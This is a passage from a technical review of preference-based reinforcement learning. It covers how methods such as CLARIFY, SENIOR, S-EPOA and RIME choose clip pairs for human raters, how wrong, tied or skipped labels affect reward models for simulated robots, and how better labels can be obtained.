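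S-EPOA outperformed four other label-based methods in most of the experiments, but easier questions explain only part of this. Its agents had practised their skills for 500,000 to a million steps before labelling began, compared with the 9,000 steps of practice listed in PEBBLE's settings. Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA's parts separately on the running quadruped. Learning skills first helped a lot even when the program still chose pairs by disagreement, and the new selection rule helped further. S-EPOA also did better than the other methods on this task when a script labelled the pairs without errors. Since the share of rankable pairs had risen by only three percentage points, its pairs were probably more useful for some reason other than more accurate labels.

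In a small test, the authors labelled 20 pairs in each of three runs per method. Their labels matched the true reward more often on pairs chosen by S-EPOA than on pairs chosen by three other methods.

*CLARIFY* uses the pairs people skip to learn what they can distinguish. A network converts each clip into 16 numbers, which are its coordinates in an abstract space. Two losses train the network to arrange the clips in that space.

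The ambiguity loss pushes apart the two clips in a pair that the rater could rank and pulls together the two clips in a pair that the rater skipped. On its own, this loss uses only whether raters could choose, not which clip they preferred. It can also move all the skipped clips to the same point, and it overfits when there are few labels.

The quadrilateral loss uses the winners. Take two answered pairs, with winners A and C and losers B and D. The loss is

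loss = d(A, C) + d(B, D) − d(A, D) − d(C, B)

where d is the distance between two clips. Lowering it moves the two winners towards each other and the two losers towards each other, while separating each winner from the other pair's loser. Every two answered pairs make one such comparison, so 100 answers provide 4,950 of them. The result is a space in which good clips gather in one region and poor clips in another, with mediocre ones in between.

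The program then uses the distance between two clips to predict whether a rater could rank them. It divides the distances into bins and uses past answers to estimate the share of clear pairs in each bin. Next, it filters the candidates by rejection sampling, keeping each pair with a probability that depends on its bin. Bins with many clear pairs get the most weight, but a bin in which only 40% were clear still gets a little. Finally, it chooses the remaining pairs with the highest ensemble disagreement.

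With a script that skips close pairs, this raised the share of answered pairs to 76% for the dial, 63% for the hammer, 69% for sweeping and 47% for the walker. Mu and colleagues also repeated the human test on walker clips described earlier, using pairs chosen by CLARIFY instead of OPRL.

| | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that raters found clear | 53% | 63% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 67% | 87% |
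| Average return of the trained walker | 266 | 421 |

For every 100 pairs shown, OPRL therefore yielded about 36 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, and CLARIFY about 55 correct and 8 wrong. The gain in accuracy is fairly convincing, but the gain in clarity is less so because the share of clear pairs varied between runs by nearly as much as it differed between methods. The raters were again the authors, who may have recognised which method had chosen a pair. According to a summary for general readers, CLARIFY reduces unclear feedback by 20 to 40%. In this test, the share of skipped pairs fell from 47% to 37%, a drop of about a fifth, which is at the low end of that range.

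Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, choose pairs by the motion of a robot arm instead. They point out that choosing by disagreement can select clips in which the arm hardly moves, which teach the reward model little and are easy to label wrongly. Their program draws random pairs from the replay buffer and keeps the 30% with the most movement, measured by how widely the gripper's positions are spread. It then finds the main line of movement in each clip and chooses pairs whose lines point in different directions.

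The direction score uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the gripper moved but not which way it went. An arm reaching for a handle and an arm backing away from it can follow the same line, so unless the program fixes the direction some other way, such a pair may look either identical or opposite.

On six tasks with doors, windows and handles, PEBBLE succeeded 53% of the time on average, and 86% with SENIOR's selection rule and an exploration bonus added. The selection rule also helped without the bonus when Ni and colleagues added it to another method. But a script that made no mistakes labelled the pairs for every method, so more accurate labels can't explain the improvement. More movement and more varied directions probably made the pairs more informative, but nobody tested whether people find them easier to compare.

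### When a question is too easy

Showing raters the clearest pairs makes labelling easier but can make the agent less successful. Mu and colleagues tested a variant of CLARIFY that chose pairs at the distances most likely to be clear, without the rejection sampling. The success rate fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on the dial task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on the sweeping task. The sweeping result was only slightly better than the 40.0% the method achieved without either of its two losses.

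The labels came from a script that skipped close pairs and ranked the rest correctly, so wrong answers can't have caused the drop. Mu and colleagues suspect that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another. A rater might repeatedly have to choose between an arm at the dial and an arm far from it, and after a few answers the reward model would learn nothing more from that question. The same may be true of human labels, since walkers trained on pairs with high agreement among raters did worse at standing and walking than walkers trained on random pairs.

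But an easy question is more informative than a hard one unless its answer is already very predictable. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to each of two clips being the better one. One answer from the Bradley-Terry rater described earlier provides 0.47 bits of information when the question is easy (a gap of 2β, 88% accuracy) and 0.04 bits when it is hard (a gap of 0.5β, 62% accuracy). The program would need about 11 answers to the hard question to learn as much as it would from one answer to the easy question.

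Suppose the program can already predict with 90% confidence which clip in the easy pair is better, but can't predict the hard pair at all. An answer about the easy pair still provides 0.19 bits. It becomes less informative than an answer about the hard pair only when the program's confidence reaches about 98%. So it makes sense to avoid close pairs in general, as long as the program also avoids questions whose answers it can predict almost perfectly.

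Choosing pairs by information gain automatically avoids those for which all the reward models confidently predict the same answer, because their information gain is close to zero. CLARIFY achieves something similar by filtering for clarity and then choosing the pairs with the most disagreement. The variant that chose only the clearest pairs had no comparable step.

Hu and colleagues found that learning how two clips rank may do little to improve the policy if the agent no longer behaves as it did in either one.

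The benefit of better selection may also be limited. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that rules based on uncertainty often seem to do better than random choice. But in *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on preferences that involve several objectives, choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large improved performance only modestly. With the number of queries fixed, performance depended more on how much behaviour each query covered than on which segments the program picked. However, those labels came from simulated raters. Careful selection may help people more because they find some pairs much harder than others.

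### Whether easy pairs can also be recent

A rule that selects pairs with large differences from the whole replay buffer will tend to choose old clips. In the earlier example of a steadily improving agent, two runs from its whole history differed roughly nine times as much as two runs of its latest policy. The easiest pairs to label would usually compare a recent run with a much older one, which is the kind of query QPA is designed to avoid.

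The program could look for the clearest pairs among recent runs only. Whether it would find any that are clear enough to rank depends on how much those runs vary. Under the mildest rule in *S-EPOA*, the scripted rater could rank only about one pair in 75 from the earlier example policy, which averages 700 points per run. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which only 0.6 on average would be clear enough, so the program would usually find none.

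Clear pairs are easier to find if people judge the clips themselves. The same ten runs contain 200 clips that earn about 35 points each. If the clips vary independently, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and a rater needs a difference of half the average clip's return, about 110 of the 19,900 possible pairs would be clear enough. That would be plenty for a labelling session, but nearly all of them would include one of the same few unusually good or bad clips, so the program would face the lack of variety that hurt the clearest-pairs version of CLARIFY. A real walker that occasionally stumbles would provide more clear pairs, though many of them would give the same information about stumbling.

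The main methods have been tried with recent behaviour to very different degrees.

| Method | Source of the pairs | Tried with recent-policy queries? | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Random actions | No | 15 people in simulation, 12 with a robot |
| S-EPOA | Runs of different skills | No | The authors |
| CLARIFY | A fixed dataset | No | The authors |
| SENIOR | The whole replay buffer | Only as a rival to QPA | None |
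| DUO | Stored runs that the current policy could plausibly produce | Yes | One person |

A program could apply SENIOR's motion scores to recent clips. Ni and colleagues instead compared the complete method with QPA, which averaged 53% success on the six tasks, so their comparison doesn't show whether the scores would improve QPA. The scores might help less late in training, when a competent arm reaches for the handle in much the same direction every time.

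CLARIFY would need a bigger change because it collects all its labels before the policy starts to learn, so there is no current policy to draw clips from. If it collected labels during training instead, the network would have to embed new kinds of behaviour before raters had labelled any examples of them. Its predictions of which pairs raters could tell apart would probably be least reliable for the newest clips.

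S-EPOA comes closer to using recent behaviour because its skills all belong to one policy that is still learning. But the agent acts with whichever skill currently seems best for the task, so a pair with a large difference in return is likely to include a skill the agent no longer uses. PB² also creates differences on purpose, but it requires its three current policies to earn similar returns, so its pairs are more relevant to what the agent is doing now. These pairs are easier to label only if people can judge a visible difference between two runs that earn about the same written reward.

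DUO comes closest to combining the two aims. It filters for on-policy behaviour, and its ranking avoids the pairs the entropy rule selects, where the predicted preference is close to even. But it does not measure whether a person can tell the two clips apart. If Proposition 1 is right about close pairs, ranking by the range of predictions would favour them, just as ranking by variance does.

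## What wrong, tied and skipped labels do to training

People will label some recent pairs wrongly, however a program selects them. The damage to training depends more on which pairs are mislabelled and whether the errors are biased in the same direction than on how many there are.

### One close pair in the loss function

Suppose two clips show almost the same stride, and clip A is better by half a point. The reward model's lead for A is R(A) − R(B), the difference between its summed rewards for the two clips. The table shows the cross-entropy loss for each possible label as that lead grows.

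| Model's lead for A | Probability of A | Loss, label "A" | Loss, label "B" | Loss, tie label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 2.02 |

If the rater picks B by mistake, a policy that copies B scores only half a point less than one that copies A. But a hard label, whether a correct "A" or a wrong "B", pushes the model equally towards a large gap that doesn't exist, because the loss keeps falling as the model scores the chosen clip further above the other. The loss for a tie label is lowest when the model scores both clips the same, which is close to the truth.

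The network can only score one clip above the other by using some feature that differs between them. If the walker's knee was slightly more bent in B, the network may learn to score bent knees higher in general, and the policy will then bend the walker's knees further.

When raters guess, their labels on many similar pairs partly cancel out. Suppose raters label ten pairs that differ only in the knee, and choose by tossing a coin. The labels will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and a model fitted to a 7 to 3 split gives the knee chosen more often a lead of ln(7/3), or 0.85. With 100 such labels, a typical imbalance of 55 to 45 produces a lead of only 0.2. Just ten tie labels would have given a lead of zero.

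A mistake on an obvious pair affects the model much more than a mistake on a close one. If the model already scores the better clip 4 higher, one wrong label reduces that lead as strongly as 55 correct labels increase it. If one label in ten is wrong on pairs like this, the lead settles at ln 9, or 2.2, however large the true gap is. Errors confined to close pairs leave these large differences intact. This helps recent-policy queries, as long as they include enough clear pairs for the model to learn from.

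### Errors that lean the same way

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random guesses, but it makes the reward model more likely to learn a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about language models, considers how raters' condition while labelling can shift their judgement in one direction. In its example, the shift raises the probability of one choice from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry formula.

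With 100 labels, chance typically moves the split by five percentage points, so a three-point shift is hard to detect. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by only half a point, and the model will learn the shift as if it were a real preference. Training the policy on the learned reward can then make the bias more visible in its behaviour. If most raters slightly prefer a bouncy stride, recent pairs that are otherwise equal will all push the walker towards bouncing.

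*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It trained reward models for language on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the ratings did little harm, while random labels did more. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half and 53% with all. But a shift in how raters use a scale is different from a preference for one kind of behaviour, because the ranking of the answers may hardly change if everybody's ratings move by the same amount.

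Even random labelling errors can bias a reward model in a particular direction if its inputs include irrelevant features. In simulations, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that noisy labels and distracting features together caused a large loss in performance, and that adding more noisy labels seemed to make the loss worse. In a feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the kind of behaviour the raters had labelled, but further from it on the behaviour that occurred during reinforcement learning. A reward model can therefore look accurate on its own training data and still train the policy towards the wrong behaviour. This supports asking raters about recent behaviour, where the reward model's errors show up, but new labels with the same labelling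 errors would not correct them.

### The simulated raters of B-Pref

*B-Pref* (2021) tested how several kinds of rater error affect training. Each of its scripted raters bases its labels on the true return but has one flaw.

| Rater | Rule |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Chooses the clip with the higher return |
| Random | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with noise of one point |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer on 10% of queries, whatever the gap |
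| Short-sighted | Counts each step 10% less than the one after it |
| Skipping | Skips the pair if both clips earn less than a threshold |
| Tying | Answers "equal" if the returns differ by less than a threshold |

The short-sighted rater bases about 65% of its judgement on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The threshold for skips and ties is 10% of the current policy's average reward per clip.

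These rules would affect recent pairs very differently. In the earlier example, the policy averages 700 points per run and 35 per clip, and its clips vary independently. The threshold is 3.5 points, so the tying rater would call about 42% of recent pairs equal. The skipping rater would hardly ever skip a pair, because it does so only when both clips are very bad. Its rule represents a rater who sees nothing worth rewarding, which is mostly a problem early in training. The random rater would get about 9% of these pairs wrong, nearly as many as the mistaken rater, but over 90% of its mistakes would be on pairs less than three points apart.

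The experiments trained a walker and a quadruped to walk, and a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into a target area. *B-Pref* ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, ten times with each rater. Both methods did fairly well with perfect, tied and skipped labels but often did badly with the mistaken and random raters. The poor results with the random rater suggest that errors on close pairs can harm training. Early in training, when a walker's clip may earn only a point or two, one point of noise makes this rater little better than chance.

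Label smoothing, a common remedy, helped little. Like the 2017 assumption of 10% random answers, it limits the model's confidence but doesn't correct any label. Similar error rates had done little harm in most of the Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues tested. This may be partly because those experiments used up to 6,800 labels per game, while *B-Pref* used at most 2,000 on its locomotion tasks.

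Ties and skips sometimes worked better than perfect labels. *RIME*, by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), reports results for PEBBLE with the same types of rater, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Perfect | Tying | Skipping | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped, walk | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Arm, hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

The quadruped result with perfect labels had a standard deviation of 194, so five runs are too few to show how large the advantage is. But *B-Pref* had found the same pattern on the quadruped. As in the loss example, the reason may be that the perfect rater's hard labels, unlike the tying rater's, exaggerate tiny gaps.

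On the quadruped, choosing pairs by the reward models' uncertainty led to more ties than other selection rules did, but also to higher returns. A high proportion of ties in recent-policy queries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pairs were badly chosen. However, the script in this test recorded a tie only when the returns really were close, whereas a person may miss a difference that matters.

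### Recording, splitting or dropping a tie

A program can record a tie as one half, make raters choose anyway, or discard the pair. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), a study of language models, argues against discarding ties because that leaves less data to learn from. It also warns that if every label is a tie, a reward model can fit the data perfectly by giving everything the same score, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. A late session of recent pairs could produce nearly all ties, although the reward model would still have the clearer labels from earlier sessions.

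*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that forcing a choice distorts the strength of the learned preference, assuming that raters who see no difference choose at random. Suppose 40% of raters prefer A, 10% prefer B and 50% see no difference. If they all have to choose, A gets 65% of the votes, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of ln(65/35), or 0.62.

A version of the formula that allows for ties adds a parameter θ, which is greater than 1 and reflects how readily people call a tie:

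P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + θ · exp(R(B))]

The formula for P(B preferred to A) is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With the same answers, this version gives A a lead of 0.90, so forcing a choice understated the gap by nearly a third.

Recording each tie as one half doesn't correct this, because the average label is still 65%. It does remove the randomness of the coin toss, which matters when there are only a few labels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* considers the extra parameter unnecessary, since a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people will call a tie. That seems right for most purposes, but the case for the parameter is stronger when raters call ties on half the pairs, as they might late in training.

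Skips add no false information, but if people mostly skip recent pairs, the labels they do give will describe older or more unusual behaviour. The reward model then learns little about the small differences the policy is currently exploring.

### How RIME filters suspect labels

*RIME* adds a filter to PEBBLE to catch wrong labels before the reward model learns from them. The filter relies on the finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that contradicts what the model has learned so far has a high loss, so the filter treats it as suspect.

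1. During the initial exploration, the program trains the reward model to predict the agent's exploration bonus. The model therefore doesn't start from random scores when the labels arrive.
2. At each later update, the program notes ρ, the highest loss among the labels it trusted last time.
3. It trusts every label whose loss is below −ln ρ + ρ/2 + m·s, where s is the standard deviation of the losses. The multiplier m falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter.
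4. If a label's loss is above 6.9, meaning that the model gave the rater's choice less than one chance in a thousand, the program reverses the label.
5. It leaves the labels in between out of that update.

The first two terms of the threshold come from the following argument. If no correct label has a loss above 0.2, the model must give the better clip in every pair a probability of at least 82%. A wrong label therefore has a probability of at most 18% and a loss of at least 1.71, so any threshold between 0.2 and 1.71 would separate the wrong labels from the correct ones.

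This argument fails for close pairs. If the model gives each of two similar clips a 50% chance, the right and wrong labels both have a loss of 0.69, so the filter can't separate them. The filter can also discard correct labels. Suppose a rater notices a badly placed foot that the model hasn't learned to recognise, and the model gives the rater's choice only a 10% chance. The loss is 2.3, and unless the extra tolerance m·s is large enough, the program discards the label that would have taught the model about the foot. If the model gives the rater's choice a low enough probability, the program reverses the label.

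Recent-policy queries make this more likely because they show behaviour the model was trained on few labels for. Cheng and colleagues added the extra tolerance to handle such changes in behaviour, but it shrinks as training goes on, just as the remaining differences become subtle.

RIME was tested mainly with a script that reversed labels at random. For each task, the first three columns of results use the same number of labels, and the last two use twice as many.

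| Task | RIME, 10% wrong | RIME, 20% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong, twice the labels | PEBBLE, 30% wrong, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Quadruped, walk | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Arm, press button | 99.9% | 92% | 39% | 80% | 22% |

RIME helped against random errors, but at a 30% error rate it still needed many more labels. Labels lose all their information as the error rate approaches 50%. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that every method it tested on simulated quadrupeds got worse near that rate.

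Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward written by experts, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and did much better than the one trained with PEBBLE. Given the simulated results, this is surprisingly good for such a high error rate. The students may have differed from the experts mostly on pairs where either answer was acceptable, or they may have used a different but sensible standard. The study doesn't report which pairs they got wrong, and the task is too different from the others for a direct comparison.

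### Tolerating errors without identifying them

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids judging individual labels. It keeps a set of possible reward functions and removes those that contradict too many labels in a batch. With ten labels in a batch and an allowance of 20%, a reward function stays in the set if it agrees with at least eight of them. The true reward function therefore stays in the set as long as no more than two labels are wrong.

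On a walker task, planning with the true reward scored 473. The method scored 459 with perfect labels and 417 with 30% of them wrong, while a PEBBLE-based baseline fell from 444 to 277. However, the wrong labels came from a script that reversed a set share of each batch, and the method's allowance for wrong labels matched that share exactly.

People's mistakes won't be spread so evenly. Even if each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches would contain more than two errors. Recent-policy queries could make this worse by producing whole batches of close pairs. If four of ten labels are wrong, the true reward function agrees with only six, and the method permanently removes it. Allowing more errors per batch would prevent this, but each batch would then rule out fewer wrong reward functions.

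### When errors depend on the pair

Most tests of robustness reverse labels at random, although recent-policy queries should produce errors mainly on similar pairs. Li, Kethireddy and Das studied this kind of error in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). Their scripted raters chose which labels to get wrong in several ways:

- **Similarity.** The rater is wrong on pairs whose recorded states and actions are closest. Another version first compresses the clips with a neural network and measures the distance between the results.
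- **Uncertainty.** The rater is wrong on pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal returns.
- **Magnitude.** The rater is more likely to be wrong when one clip involves much stronger forces in the joints, which can make movement look unstable.
- **Hybrid.** The rater is wrong on pairs that score highly on a mix of uncertainty and one of the other measures.
- **Adversarial.** The rater is wrong where RIME's filter is least likely to notice. This requires knowing the correct labels, so no real rater would behave this way.

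The tests covered walker walking, cheetah running, quadruped walking and three robot-arm tasks, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong and five runs per setting. The table shows the final returns with 30% wrong labels. The last column shows the results of combining similarity and uncertainty.

| Task and method | Random errors | Similar pairs | Uncertain pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, RIME | 363 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
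| Walker, PEBBLE | 535 | 361 | 280 | 391 |
| Cheetah, RIME | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| Cheetah, PEBBLE | 466 | 399 | 322 | 514 |
| Quadruped, RIME | 313 | 214 | 195 | 156 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 130 | 136 | 146 | 154 |

Li and colleagues argue that errors on similar pairs should do less harm because such pairs usually have similar rewards. With RIME, this held for the walker at error rates of 20% and above. But errors on similar pairs gave lower returns than random errors in 8 of 12 comparisons on the three locomotion tasks and in 10 of 12 on the arm tasks. These errors may do more harm on the arm tasks because of pairs like the two reaches for the dial described earlier.

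These scripts also make more errors than a person who can't see a difference. The uncertainty script gives the wrong answer on every pair below its threshold, and the similarity script appears to do the same. A person who guessed would be right half the time, and the errors would partly cancel. A rater who is always wrong on similar pairs trains the reward model to rank them consistently in reverse. The scripts therefore test systematic error, which is more like raters all preferring the bouncy stride than raters being unable to tell two strides apart.

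RIME's filter was less useful against targeted errors than against random ones. Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and the exploration method RUNE, none of which filters labels. RIME came first in 6% of the cheetah comparisons, 37% of the walker comparisons and 44% of the quadruped comparisons. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME did worse than that only on the cheetah. With 40% of labels wrong on pairs that were both similar and uncertain, the cheetah trained with RIME earned almost nothing, while the one trained with PEBBLE earned 280.

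Differences between single results are not very reliable. With 30% random errors and 1,000 labels, RIME's walker averaged 363 points in this study but 741 in the original, while PEBBLE's averaged 535 in this study and 431 in the original. Standard deviations above 100 are common in both studies. Li and colleagues tried several weightings for the mix of magnitude and uncertainty and reported the most damaging one, so that kind of error looks worse than it would with a typical mix.

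Their last experiment replaced the script with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of image-reading models, so the errors were the models' own. The smallest model compared pictures of a pole balanced on a cart and was wrong 46% of the time, mostly when the pole leaned at similar angles in both pictures. The agent still learned reasonably well, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for the same rate of random errors. This is the clearest case in which errors on similar pairs did little damage. But an agent trained on labels from a larger model with a 7% error rate did worse than one trained with random errors at that rate (−158 against −22), and the larger models had only one run each. In a robot football task, error rates ranged from 30% to 46%, and no agent solved the task, whether the errors were the models' own or random.

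In the pole task, the smallest model's correct answers on clear pairs were enough to teach the agent that upright is better than fallen. Recent-policy queries could leave out such pairs. If the program had shown the model only recent pictures from an agent that already kept the pole nearly upright, most of the pairs would have been the kind the model got wrong. In the *PB²* simulations, QPA lost much of its advantage in this situation. None of the experiments by Li and colleagues restricted the pairs to recent behaviour, so we can't tell from them how few clear pairs are enough.

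## Ways to get better labels from the same behaviour

When both clips must come from the recent policy, many pairs will be close in quality no matter how a program picks them. Researchers can still change what they ask about the clips, how long the clips are, how they prepare the raters, and how many raters see each pair.

### Letting the rater choose the easier pair

A rater who can't rank one pair of clips may easily rank another. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore show the rater two pairs at once, in what they call a distinguishability query. The rater says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better clip in that pair and leaves the other pair unlabelled.

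The answer contains information about how strong a preference is. Suppose one pair consists of clips A and B and the other of clips C and D. If the rater calls A and B easier to tell apart and then prefers A, the program can infer that

R(A) − R(B) > |R(C) − R(D)|

whereas an ordinary label shows only that R(A) is greater than R(B). According to *ResponseRank*, the method trains the reward model on a composite of pairwise losses. The simplest loss of that kind would add two terms. One is the usual cross-entropy for preferring A to B, and the other applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the sizes of the gaps:

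P(A and B easier) = exp(|R(A) − R(B)|) / [exp(|R(A) − R(B)|) + exp(|R(C) − R(D)|)]

If the model's scores for A and B differ by 1 and its scores for C and D differ by 3, this probability is 12% and the second term is 2.1. Training would then widen the gap between A and B and narrow the gap between C and D.

Strength of preference matters when an agent has to weigh a risk. In the earlier gambling example, perfect labels on ordinary pairs couldn't show whether the agent should play safe or risk losing 10 points, but one perfect answer to a distinguishability query could. The rater says whether the win is easier to tell from the safe result than the loss is. If the win is 9 points, the loss is further from the safe result and the agent shouldn't gamble, but if the win is 11 points, it should. A rater whose judgement of gaps has a β of 10 would answer correctly only 52% of the time, though, so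 the program would still need many answers.

The gain in label accuracy is probably modest too. If a rater with a β of 10 sees two typical pairs of recent clips from the example policy and always spots the pair with the larger gap, the average gap in the labelled pair rises from about 5 points to 7, and accuracy rises from about 62% to 67%. The rater has to watch four clips to give that one label. Labelling both pairs would produce the same label plus a less reliable one, so the new query is worthwhile only if the information about strength is useful or raters find the query much less tiring.

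Feng and colleagues report faster learning, particularly on classical control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most. According to a summary of *Comparing Comparisons* for general readers, people also found the questions easier to answer. This helps over a long session, although it doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

People can also mean different things by "easier to tell apart". A rater who judges by appearance will find the hopping and shuffling walkers easier to tell apart than the two robot arms at the dial, so the program will wrongly infer a strong preference between the walkers.

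*Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) gives some evidence that people can judge difficulty, at least for images. Its annotators said which of two handwritten characters was easier to read. One said the choice was easy if they could read one of the two, and another found the first two questions easy and the third hard. By the same logic, a distinguishability query should work best when at least one of its pairs is clear, which may be rare late in training. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, but its answers came from scores already in a dataset, so it doesn't show how well people can give them.

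### What longer and shorter clips hide

A short clip leaves out what led up to it and what comes next, such as a crash just after a clip of a speeding car ends. A longer clip shows more of the consequences but makes it harder to know which moment determined the rater's choice. A walker that moves well for 25 seconds and stumbles once may lose to one that shuffles throughout, and the reward model has to learn from other labels that the stumble was the reason.

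Longer clips make recent pairs easier to rank only if the gap between two runs grows faster than the rater's errors. If each step varies independently, the average gap grows with the square root of the clip's length. For the example policy, it is about 5 points at 50 steps, 10 at 200 and 22 for a whole run of 1,000. If the rater's β stays at 10, accuracy rises from 62% to 73% and then 90%. But a longer clip is harder to take in and remember. If the rater's errors build up from step to step in the same way as the gap, β grows just as fast and accuracy stays at 62%.

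Longer clips help much more when one run is slightly better throughout. The gap between the runs then grows in proportion to clip length, and accuracy reaches 73% at 200 steps and 90% at 1,000, even if the rater's errors build up. So long clips should help people rank two recent versions of a policy that differ in their general gait, but may not help at all if the versions differ only in an occasional lucky stride.

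The main drawback of showing raters full runs is the time it takes. At 50 steps per 1.5 seconds, a full run lasts 30 seconds. The raters in the 2017 experiments could have answered six to ten short queries in that time.

Longer clips can also reduce the mismatch between people's standards and the summed-reward formula, which is why *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories. It mostly pairs a trajectory from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy, such as a simple hand-written controller. Only one trajectory in each such pair is recent, but every answer still concerns the agent's current behaviour.

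### Rankings and grades

Four clips make two separate pairs, but if a rater ranks all four, the program gets six comparisons. The usual formula for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, use to learn preferences from small groups of items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. For three clips,

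P(A, then B, then C) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))] × exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))]

With two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For three clips that are 5 points apart, a rater with a β of 10 gives the correct order 32% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

Ranking four clips doesn't make them less alike, so each of the six resulting comparisons is as hard, on average, as any other comparison of recent clips. The errors are also linked, because a rater who misjudges one clip may misplace it relative to the other three. This means the six comparisons provide less information than six comparisons of separate clips. The rater also has to keep several moving bodies in mind at once, which is much harder than comparing documents on a page.

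*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) studies both rankings and absolute feedback, in which a person rates each item on its own. That paper and the one by Thekumparampil and colleagues mainly address how to choose the most informative lists within a limited budget. Neither addresses how many video clips people can reliably rank in one list.

In a graded comparison, raters say how much better one clip is than the other. *ResponseRank* describes a slider from −1 to 1, where the distance from zero represents the difference in reward, and a simpler method in which people label the strength of each choice. Grades can prevent the exaggerated score gaps that hard labels produce on close pairs. If a rater sets the slider at 0.1, slightly in A's favour, and the program records this as a 55% preference for A, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.2 above B.

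But raters use sliders differently. One may put nearly every answer near the ends and another near the middle, so the program has to adjust for each person's habits. Grades can also be unstable, as the reversals of "slight" preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest.

The coarsest graded scale adds one answer, "about equal", to the choice between two behaviours. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found that this option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. Those answers came from simulated users, because the study's human participants always had to choose one behaviour over the other.

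### Teaching raters a shared standard

Extra answer options won't help when raters see a difference clearly but judge it by another standard. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether preparation can bring raters to a chosen standard. Participants learned the rules and point values of a delivery game like the one Knox and colleagues used, then compared short routes. In the main experiments, the researchers steered one group towards summed reward and another towards regret, and left a third group alone. They tried three approaches:

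- **Showing the numbers.** The summed reward or regret of each route appeared on the screen, but nobody told participants to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. In a follow-up, they then labelled routes in a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards.
- **Rewording the question.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

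| Approach | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

These are some of the best human data on what a researcher can change without changing the clips. Showing raters the numbers is useful only as a proof of concept, because nobody would need raters if the true reward were known. Training is practical, but it takes time and attention. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired participants, who reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned summed reward. Even without steering, participants were closer to regret than to summed reward, which also left less room for a shift toward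 regret.

Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to direct attention to where the path led. Instead, the wording significantly shifted answers towards regret.

Labels that agreed more closely with a standard mostly led to better reward models, with one exception. When raters who had been trained to add up rewards labelled the same game, their labels fitted the summed-reward formula well but produced a worse reward model than the untrained group's labels. The researchers attribute this to summed reward itself, because labels based on it don't always contain enough information to recover the reward. The gambling example has the same problem.

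These methods would be harder to apply to a walker. The two routes in each pair started from the same place, whereas recent clips usually start with the body in different positions. Participants also knew the true reward, but nobody can calculate the regret of a walker's stumble. A trainer could instead teach raters with worked examples, such as a clip of a walker catching its balance next to one of a walker about to fall. The researchers suggest teaching regret through intuition, since people seem to use something like it without training.

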